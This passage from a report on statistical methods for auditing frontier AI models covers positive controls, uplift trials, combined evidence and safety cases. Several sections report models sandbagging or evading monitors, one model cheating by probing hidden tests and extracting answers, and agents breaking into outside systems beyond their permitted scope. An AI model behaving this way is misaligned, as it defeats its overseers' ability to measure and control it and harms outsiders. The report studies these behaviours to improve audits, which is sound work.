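Auditors also need controls to estimate how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable models. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failures in a row then have a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An auditor using ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 of them without harm to match that single failure, if a dangerous model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on those models.

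The best control is a model only just over the capability threshold, because a much stronger one can make the test look more sensitive than it is. The newer version of Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in about 60% of runs, so a model that good would almost never fail ten in a row. But a model that succeeds in 10% of runs, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, would fail all ten 35% of the time.

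The calculation also depends on counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. If an expert sending 100 prompts wrongly decides early on that the model is weak at some technique, the expert will probably avoid it in the remaining prompts, so they will all share the same mistake. An auditor who counted the prompts as 100 independent failures would report an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, whereas counting the campaign as one failed trial gives an upper bound of 95%.

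### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers might train this behaviour in, by accident or on purpose, or it might arise from the model's own reasoning that a high score would lead to restrictions. If the model under audit sandbags and the positive control does not, the control's success rate would overstate the test's sensitivity for the audited model.

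In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models. Two hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to work out which models were hiding ability. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. The team correctly identified one of the two models hiding ability, but it missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

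The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct answers. This time they judged two of the five models correctly. That is still a poor result, but five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its ability. It also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This matters less when testing whether a capability exists, because the auditor wants the model's best score regardless of why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that choose to underperform. Training on answers from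 other tests didn't work, and an auditor may have no correct answer to train on if the task is to invent a new attack.

Auditors can also look for patterns in a model's wrong answers. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the model knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A more capable model could also evade this test by guessing at random or imitating a weaker model.

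*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is hard to detect because it is relative to a true ability that the auditor may not know. Its test gives the model the same kind of task with and without a warning that a high score will lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. A lower score with the warning would reveal underperformance, but only if the model doesn't also underperform without it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises evidence that the results of probes vary between models and don't carry over well from one kind of deception to another.

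OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

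OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so none of this shows that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for very long-term goals. The auditor therefore has to allow for a model underperforming unprompted, though nobody knows well how likely that is.

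Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability throughout the audit. A campaign that otherwise succeeds against 90% of dangerous models would then fail against such a model with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

and the likelihood ratio of a failure would be 0.28/0.90 = 0.31 instead of 0.11. Three failed campaigns would leave it at about 0.28 instead of 0.0014, because a model that hides its ability once would probably do so every time. Training the model on correct answers before the campaign would do more to lower the ratio than repeating the campaign.

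### When a test is too easy

A test can also be too easy to measure what a strong model can do. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the model succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and its position depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

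AISI reached a similar ceiling with its own shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the token cap low to compare models over time, because without it success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend but unsuitable for deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability.

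GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
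|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. The auditor should fix the loopholes and rerun those tasks or, if there is no time, report the full range of results under the different scoring methods.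 If the claim is about hacking, cheating is evidence of skill, and the auditor should count it separately.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. A model that gets nearly everything right on a test may be barely able to do the hardest task or capable of much harder ones. To show that a model is below a capability threshold, the auditor therefore needs tasks at least as hard as the threshold, and the model has to fail them despite strong elicitation. The conclusion should cover only those tasks. Irregular limited its finding on GPT-6 Astra this way, writing that the "capabilities we observed" did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

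### When a test reaches real systems

Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Of AISI's 122 live-internet runs, 10 involved unsanctioned action, a rate of 8.2% (95% interval about 4% to 15%). At that rate, ten more runs would have a 57% chance of at least one such incident. An auditor who wanted 300 runs to get a tighter bound should expect about 25 of them to affect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

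Simulation avoids this harm but makes the results harder to interpret. AISI's main doubt about its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra was that the model may have attacked because it thought nothing was real, and OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope. An attack in a simulation is therefore still a warning, even if the model believed it was in one.

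For most capability questions, an auditor can copy real software onto an isolated network and add the defences a real target would have. This makes the test realistic without exposing anyone else's systems. The auditor should check the isolation before testing, because a model good enough to be worth testing may also be able to break out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and now monitors every run in which an Astra model uses tools, alerting staff who can stop it. The auditor should use live systems only as a last resort, with their owners' permission and with someone ready to end the run. Before testing starts, the auditor should also set the number of live runs and a rule that the first unsanctioned action stops the rest.

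## Measuring how much a model helps people

A capability test measures what a model can do by itself, but many developers' thresholds concern uplift, which is how much further people get with the model than without it. The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. The auditor recruits people who resemble the attackers of concern and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group gets the model and ordinary resources such as search engines, and the other gets only the ordinary resources. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and the auditor counts how many people in each group reach an endpoint fixed in advance.

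This is the same two-group comparison as in a bias audit, so the statistics of hiring audits transfer most directly here. The completion rate replaces the selection rate, the ratio of completion rates replaces the impact ratio, and the significance tests stay the same. Random assignment also makes the trial's two groups alike except for chance, so the auditor can attribute a reliable difference to the model. In a hiring audit, a difference between men and women may instead reflect the applicants' training or experience.

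### Novices in a laboratory

In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

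The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the team chose materials so that combining those from the separate tasks would not produce anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their samples did not.

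Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, so a difference of one person would make the models count as a disadvantage under the four-fifths rule. The team used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which tests only whether the models helped, and got a p-value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, about three trials in four would give a result at least this favourable to them.

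After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the required virus yield to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach the original target. They also replaced a z-test with Fisher's test because so few people finished. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so nobody could have chosen them to favour a particular result.

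The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The first comparison is less prone to bias because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding them could skew the result, since people may drop out for reasons related to the help they were getting.

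After seeing how few people had finished, the team also used a Bayesian model to pool all five tasks in the trial (including pipetting and measuring RNA). They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. An auditor can't estimate the effect on a longer project by multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step. For the three-task core sequence, that would give 2.7, but the estimate from the same Bayesian model was only 1.32.

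People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than being ahead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones.

### What the null result leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates is

−0.014 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = −0.014 ± 0.075,

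or from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The models could therefore have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to almost 13%, close to a doubling. The formula is rough with only nine completions in total. The team's interval for the ratio, which suits small counts better, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and so includes more than a doubling.

The tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. At the completion rate observed, the team calculates that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

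The sample-size formula for two harm rates also works for two completion rates. Starting from 6.6%, with a two-sided 5% cutoff, it gives these approximate group sizes:

| Effect of the model on the completion rate | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | 32 | 53 |
| Three times as high | 100 | 165 |
| Twice as high | 320 | 530 |
| 1.5 times as high | 1,090 | 1,810 |

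Each participant in the trial attended for about 148 hours. Repeating it with 320 people per group would take about 95,000 participant-hours, compared with fewer than 23,000 in the original.

An easier way to gain statistical power is to choose an endpoint that more people reach, such as an intermediate step. The auditor then has more successes to compare, but they are less direct evidence about the harm, because a model that helps many people start an experiment may not help any of them finish it.

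### Showing that the help is small

A developer who wants to claim that a model provides little uplift needs an equivalence test, with a preset margin for the largest acceptable difference. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For uplift, only the upper end matters, because a model that hinders attackers isn't a danger.

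In the laboratory trial, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to +5 percentage points. An auditor using a margin of ten points would conclude that any help was acceptably small, but with a margin of three points the trial would be inconclusive. A ten-point rise would make completion about two and a half times as common, so an auditor would have to defend a ten-point margin before seeing the data.

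The auditor also has to choose whether to measure the effect as a difference or a ratio. By the simple formula, the trial rules out a rise of 6.6 points, which would double the observed baseline. But it doesn't rule out a doubling of the true baseline, because the 90% interval for the ratio extends to about 2.3. The results differ because the baseline comes from five people and is therefore uncertain. If the true baseline were 4%, a rise of five points would more than double it.

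An equivalence test prevents a model from passing just because the trial was small, but it needs many participants. If the model makes no difference and the baseline is 6.6%, an auditor needs about 370 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, and about 1,070 for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1.5-fold rise. Choosing the margin also requires a judgement, which trial data cannot settle, about how many additional capable attackers the public should tolerate.

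### A proposed standard and its critics

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard for uplift trials that requires equivalence tests and 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. Their example of such an effect is U ≥ 5, where U is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it.

Designing a trial for 95% power instead of 80% cuts the chance of missing a dangerous effect from 20% to 5% and requires about 65% more participants. Most earlier trials were far too small to reach 95% power. In the trials on biological and similar weapons that Vaccaro and colleagues review, the published group sizes range from four teams to 25 people.

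*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a protocol on volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. It favors describing in detail how people use the model, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does need one, and a description doesn't show how often a trial of that size would miss a real effect.

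Describing what the models did is still useful alongside the statistical test. In the laboratory trial, transcripts showed that models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling them. An auditor who learns that a newer model no longer makes those mistakes should put less weight on the trial's null result.

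The choice of U ≥ 5 matters more than the choice of power. A trial with 53 people per group would meet the 95% standard for detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6%, so the laboratory trial was large enough to meet it, and its interval excludes such a rise. The trial would have met the standard without ruling out a doubling. If a thousand people attempted an attack, a doubling from 6.6% would mean 66 more successes. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do, neither of which a ratio measures.

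Like the impact ratio, U can mislead at the extremes. About 55% of people without models succeeded at growing cells, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have a U of only 1.8. U can't reach five on any task where more than 20% of people succeed without the model. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite and say this warrants the highest level of scrutiny. One success among 77 people with models and none among 76 without would qualify, although a single success would fall in the first group about half the time even if the models had no effect. The auditor should check whether the person can repeat the success and what the model contributed, then report both completion rates as well as the ratio.

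The advice on multiple outcomes has drawn more disagreement. If an auditor tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm even when the model gives no help. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so the auditor would test each outcome at the 1% level. In a trial with 320 people per group, the power to detect a doubling would then fall from 80% to 59%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore prefer lenient corrections and want reports to include the uncorrected p-values too.

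*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter cutoff of 0.5% for novel causal claims. With that cutoff, the same trial would detect a doubling only half the time. The paper cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data. That is a good reason for caution before announcing that AI improves people's work. But a safety audit needs strong evidence to claim that the model gives no dangerous help, so the strict cutoff should apply to the equivalence test. A lenient cutoff is safer for the warning signs.

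### Planning an attack on paper

Amazon applied a much stricter rule in a trial published in July 2026 as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues). In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a pre-release model and another used only a search engine. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

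To count as material uplift, an improvement in both comparisons had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

The 10% rule keeps trivial improvements from triggering a response, but it can miss large relative changes in unlikely events. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. A model that raised the chance from 4% to 8% would double it but still fall well short of a ten-point increase. Requiring success in both comparisons could also miss a model that is useful only for writing new plans or only for improving old ones.

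Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would happen. Trials on written or computer-based tasks are cheaper than laboratory trials and can cover more dangerous topics, but their results may not apply to physical work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the laboratory trial, shows how large the gap may be. Novices worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the accuracy rates is closer to 3.5.

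The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the results for six of the eight problem sets came from the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models on a fixed schedule. The study's overall result therefore depends heavily on how typical those ten people were.

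### Whether the participants resemble attackers

A trial supports conclusions only about people like its participants. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education, except in the nuclear trial, because such people probably couldn't act on the model's advice. They also excluded people with more training, who may already be able to plan an attack. The remaining participants fit a threshold about novices, such as OpenAI's High level in biology, but they don't include the experts covered by its Critical level, who might use a model to develop a new threat.

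Experts could gain more from a model than novices do. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may follow bad advice for days. An auditor needs a separate trial to make a claim about experts, and recruiting several hundred of them would be difficult.

Even novices can learn to use a model better than the participants did. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training with AI models, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, novices with models 25% and experts without models 33%.

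This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model scores far above the people using it, the measured uplift depends more on their skill with the model than on how much help it can give, and a determined attacker could close much of the gap with practice. The auditor can't make this comparison for physical tasks unless the model can operate equipment, but can give participants longer training or a coach who is good at prompting.

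People in the comparison group can also use AI without permission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that they may use it after hours or come across AI-written material in an ordinary search. Suppose a model doubles the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, but one in five people in the comparison group uses it. That group's completion rate rises to 7.9%, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, which makes the model look safer than it is. In the laboratory trial, the team blocked AI tools on the devices and network it provided. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

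As AI becomes part of ordinary search, auditors will also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. Comparing a new model with that baseline measures how much it helps an attacker who already has other models. But if each new model is compared only with the last, the baseline can drift, as it can with a chain of reference models. Auditors can avoid this by keeping a group without AI, or by adding the uplift from each generation to a running total.

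### From a harmless task to a real weapon

A stand-in task can understate or overstate the uplift. The laboratory trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help a great deal. It also supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. A novice attempting the whole project would face further obstacles, and might fail even with a model that helped with each task.

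Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. An auditor could then prefer stand-ins that have predicted well. In their worked example, a stand-in has an 88% chance of being valid, but they chose the inputs to that calculation for illustration. Their threshold for validity is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the stand-in and on the target, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. Since nobody can ethically run the most dangerous tasks, the evidence would have to come from safer pairs of tasks and might not apply to tasks involving a weapon.

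### Models that change faster than trials

The models in the laboratory trial changed while it ran. Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Adding new models kept the trial realistic, but the result is an average over several models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed instead, which makes the result easier to interpret but out of date sooner. The trial was a year old by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

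An eight-week trial also can't fit into a pre-release window like SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to fill the gap with a forecast:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …,

where the weights β come from earlier trials. An auditor would run the benchmarks on each new model and hold a new trial when the forecast crosses a limit, with occasional spot checks.

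The idea is sensible, but there is very little data to fit it with. The public studies in their review provide nine values of U, from four tasks. The gap between the laboratory and computer-based results is another reason for doubt, because models that did very well on biology benchmarks made little measurable difference to who finished the laboratory work. Auditors shouldn't clear a model based on a forecast of low uplift until new trials have confirmed similar forecasts.

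Until then, a developer could start a trial on an early version of each major model, months before release. The auditor could then compare the final version with the early one on the tasks where participants got stuck. If the final version is clearly better at those tasks, the trial's upper limit on uplift no longer applies to the final version.

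## Combining the evidence and reaching a verdict

An audit may end with a set of prompts that elicited nothing dangerous, two failed red-team campaigns, an inconclusive uplift trial and a dozen benchmark scores. The developer has to turn these into one decision about release. If every result has a likelihood ratio, the developer can multiply the ratios, but only if the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. Ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 would then give a combined ratio of 0.02. Independence requires that, among dangerous models, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The same must hold for false alarms among acceptable models.

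### When one cause blinds several tests

Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance that some shared cause blinds both. The chance that both miss becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595,

or about 6%. A third test of the same kind lowers this only to 5.1%, and no number of further tests can get it below 5%.

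If each test also raises an alarm on 10% of acceptable models, two clean results have a likelihood ratio of 0.012 when the tests are independent, but 0.073 when a shared fault might stop both from raising an alarm. With that possible fault, a third clean result lowers the ratio to 0.069, and a fourth raises it to 0.074. The ratio rises because even an acceptable model should set off an occasional alarm, so a long run of clean results starts to suggest that the tests aren't working.

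A model that hides its ability is one possible shared cause. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, the combined results can provide no more information than that strategy allows. Shared causes can also be more ordinary. Two tests may use the same grader, the same faulty tool or prompts from the same few experts.

Counting failed tests can mislead when the failures may share a cause. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology because it scored above the cut-off on three of four laboratory-troubleshooting tests, and as below Critical because it scored above the cut-off on none of four biological-design tests. All four design tests require the model to predict experimental results for proteins or viruses. Poor prompting for that kind of analysis could have lowered all four scores, so they are weaker evidence that the model is below Critical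 than four unrelated failures would be.

An auditor could measure the dependence between the two tests by running both on the same positive controls and counting how many get past both. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of dangerous models get past both tests, the auditor would need about 300 different control models, none of which does so. With ten controls and the same result, the upper bound on that rate is 26%. Auditors don't have hundreds of such models, so it is more practical to make the tests as different as possible, with different teams, tools and graders, and to train the model on correct answers before at least one of them.

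### Many capabilities at once

Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks each with an independent test that has a 5% risk of false certification. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a single positive result blocks release, missing one dangerous capability hardly matters, because the auditor will almost certainly find some of the others. But developers often respond to a positive result by adding safeguards for the capabilities they have found, and then release the model without safeguards for the one they missed.

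To keep the chance of missing any of the 20 capabilities below 5%, the auditor has to limit the risk of a miss on each test to 0.25%. For a harm-rate limit of 1%, this only about doubles the number of clean trials needed per capability, from 299 to about 600.

The Bonferroni correction also divides 5% by 20, but researchers normally use it to limit false alarms, which are the wrong error to limit here. If the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, a test with 95% power at the 5% cutoff has only 72% power at 0.25%. The auditor would miss between five and six out of 20 dangerous capabilities on average, instead of one. False alarms are also easier to correct, because the auditor can repeat a positive test on new tasks before anyone acts on it.

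The 64% figure assumes that the tests fail independently. If all 20 fail together or not at all, the chance of missing at least one capability falls to 5%, but any failure then misses all 20.

### Testing one checkpoint after another

Developers test several versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, while they train it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes judging the release candidate together with the trend across earlier snapshots. This is sensible because a surprisingly low score from the last snapshot would stand out.

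Testing successive checkpoints and stopping at the first one that passes is dangerous for the same reason as repeating a failed test until it passes. If ten checkpoints are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The simplest remedy is to treat the earlier tests as practice and test the release candidate once, on new prompts. If the developer wants the right to try again, the auditor can make each attempt stricter, allowing a false-certification risk of 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second and so on, so the total risk never exceeds 5%. With a limit of 1%, the first attempt takes about 370 clean trials, the second about 440, and each later one about 70 more than the one before.

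Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tested both habits on real data sets, including credit defaults and US census records. In some cases, repeating an uncorrected test after each batch of data flagged fair models more than half the time. Halving the cutoff after each batch avoided this when the model stayed the same, but took longer to catch unfair models than the method they recommend.

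### Betting against a hypothesis

That method is a sequential test, which lets the auditor look at the results after every trial and stop at any time. Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and doubts that a hiring tool is fair. In each round, the tool assesses one man and one woman, and the bettor's money changes by a factor of

1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result),

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The bettor chooses the stake, λ, before seeing the results. If the tool is fair, no choice of stakes makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and declares the tool unfair at $20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often he looks.

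For a tool that passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the best stake is about 0.38. The money grows by 38% when the man passes and the woman fails, shrinks by 38% in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. It reaches $20 after about 80 pairs on average. A real bettor doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and let an algorithm adjust it using past results, which takes somewhat longer.

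The technique transfers well to catastrophic risks if the auditor bets against the hypothesis that the model is over the limit. With a limit of 1%, the factor for each trial becomes

1 + λ × (0.01 − X),

where X is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Two stakes give quite different tests:

| Stake | After a harmless output | After a harmful output | Clean trials needed to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
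| 1.01 (the maximum) | grows by 1.01% | nothing left | 299 |
| 0.505 | grows by 0.505% | halves | 595 |

With the maximum stake, the test is the same as the ordinary one, in which a single harmful output fails the model. The smaller stake requires more trials, but a model can still pass after a harmful output, with each one adding about 138 clean trials to the number required. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, which usually fails the ordinary test, will eventually pass with the smaller stake, after about 1,900 trials on average. A model whose harm rate is at or above the limit still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

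The auditor must set each stake before seeing the result and count every trial. If the model is over the limit, the chance of harm on each trial must be at least 1%, given all earlier results. Correlated prompts, such as versions of one template, break this condition, and the bettor then wins money on trials that add almost no information.

Chugg and colleagues' method lets the auditor depart from simple random sampling of prompts, and change the sampling during the test, provided that the auditor can weight each case by how common it is in the real population. If those weights are uncertain, the auditor needs limits on how wrong they could be, and nobody has such limits for requests from attackers.

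Their test can also work when the model changes during testing. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test still detected the unfairness. This is useful after release, when the auditor wants an alarm if an acceptable model gets worse. It is dangerous for certification, because money won on a safe early checkpoint would count in favour of a dangerous later one, so the auditor must restart at $1 for each new version. Betting is also still subject to the rule of three, so certifying a very low limit still takes millions of clean trials.

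### Safety cases

Much of the evidence in an audit doesn't consist of repeated trials, so no betting test can combine it. The usual alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular deployment is acceptably safe. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Broadly, OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra addresses two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Against misuse, OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, classifiers that block harmful activity, and limits on who gets the most advanced abilities. Against unauthorised action, it relies on alignment training and on monitors that can stop the model.

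The refusals would not be enough by themselves. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had 20 independent jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past the model is 83%. The argument therefore depends on the other layers and on how often they fail on the same requests.

Such a case is hard to reduce to a single probability. Suppose it needs six claims to be true and experts consider each one 95% likely. The probability that all six are true could be from 70% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. Guaranteeing a probability of at least 99%, however the claims are related, would require each claim to be more than 99.8% likely, and expert judgement isn't that precise.

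Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could shift the odds, and rejecting any safety case whose stated confidence is higher than its evidence could support. For example, two independent red-team campaigns that each cut the odds of danger ninefold would take even odds to 81 to 1 in favour of safety. A safety case with stated odds of 999 to 1 would need evidence for another roughly twelvefold shift. Kaur has not worked out how to do this for different kinds of evidence, and doubts that the idea would work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. It could still identify the most overconfident ones.

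A more serious problem is that a safety case may leave out a way for harm to occur. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. A safety case for the public products could have been entirely correct and still not covered the incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine internal use as well as released products, and that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a safety case, that means stating in advance which events would require each claim to be withdrawn, such as a new jailbreak or a change to a filter.

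### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

A developer who can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as crossed, restrict access, delay, or proceed.

Developers now commonly treat a threshold as crossed when the safeguards for it already exist. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the level of help with weapons that requires them. This approach spares the developer a difficult measurement, but also gives it less reason to attempt one. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant protections are in place. The verdict then depends on how well those protections have been tested.

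Restricting access suits abilities that defenders need, though a well-resourced attacker may pass the vetting or steal an account. Delay helps only if the developer uses the time to gather evidence or build safeguards.

The loss-ratio reasoning can compare these options when the probability of danger is uncertain. With the same losses as before (1 for a needless delay, 100 for a missed danger, and 0.2 for safeguards that cut the 100 to 10), and a probability of danger somewhere between 1% and 20%, the expected losses are:

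| Decision | If the probability is 1% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
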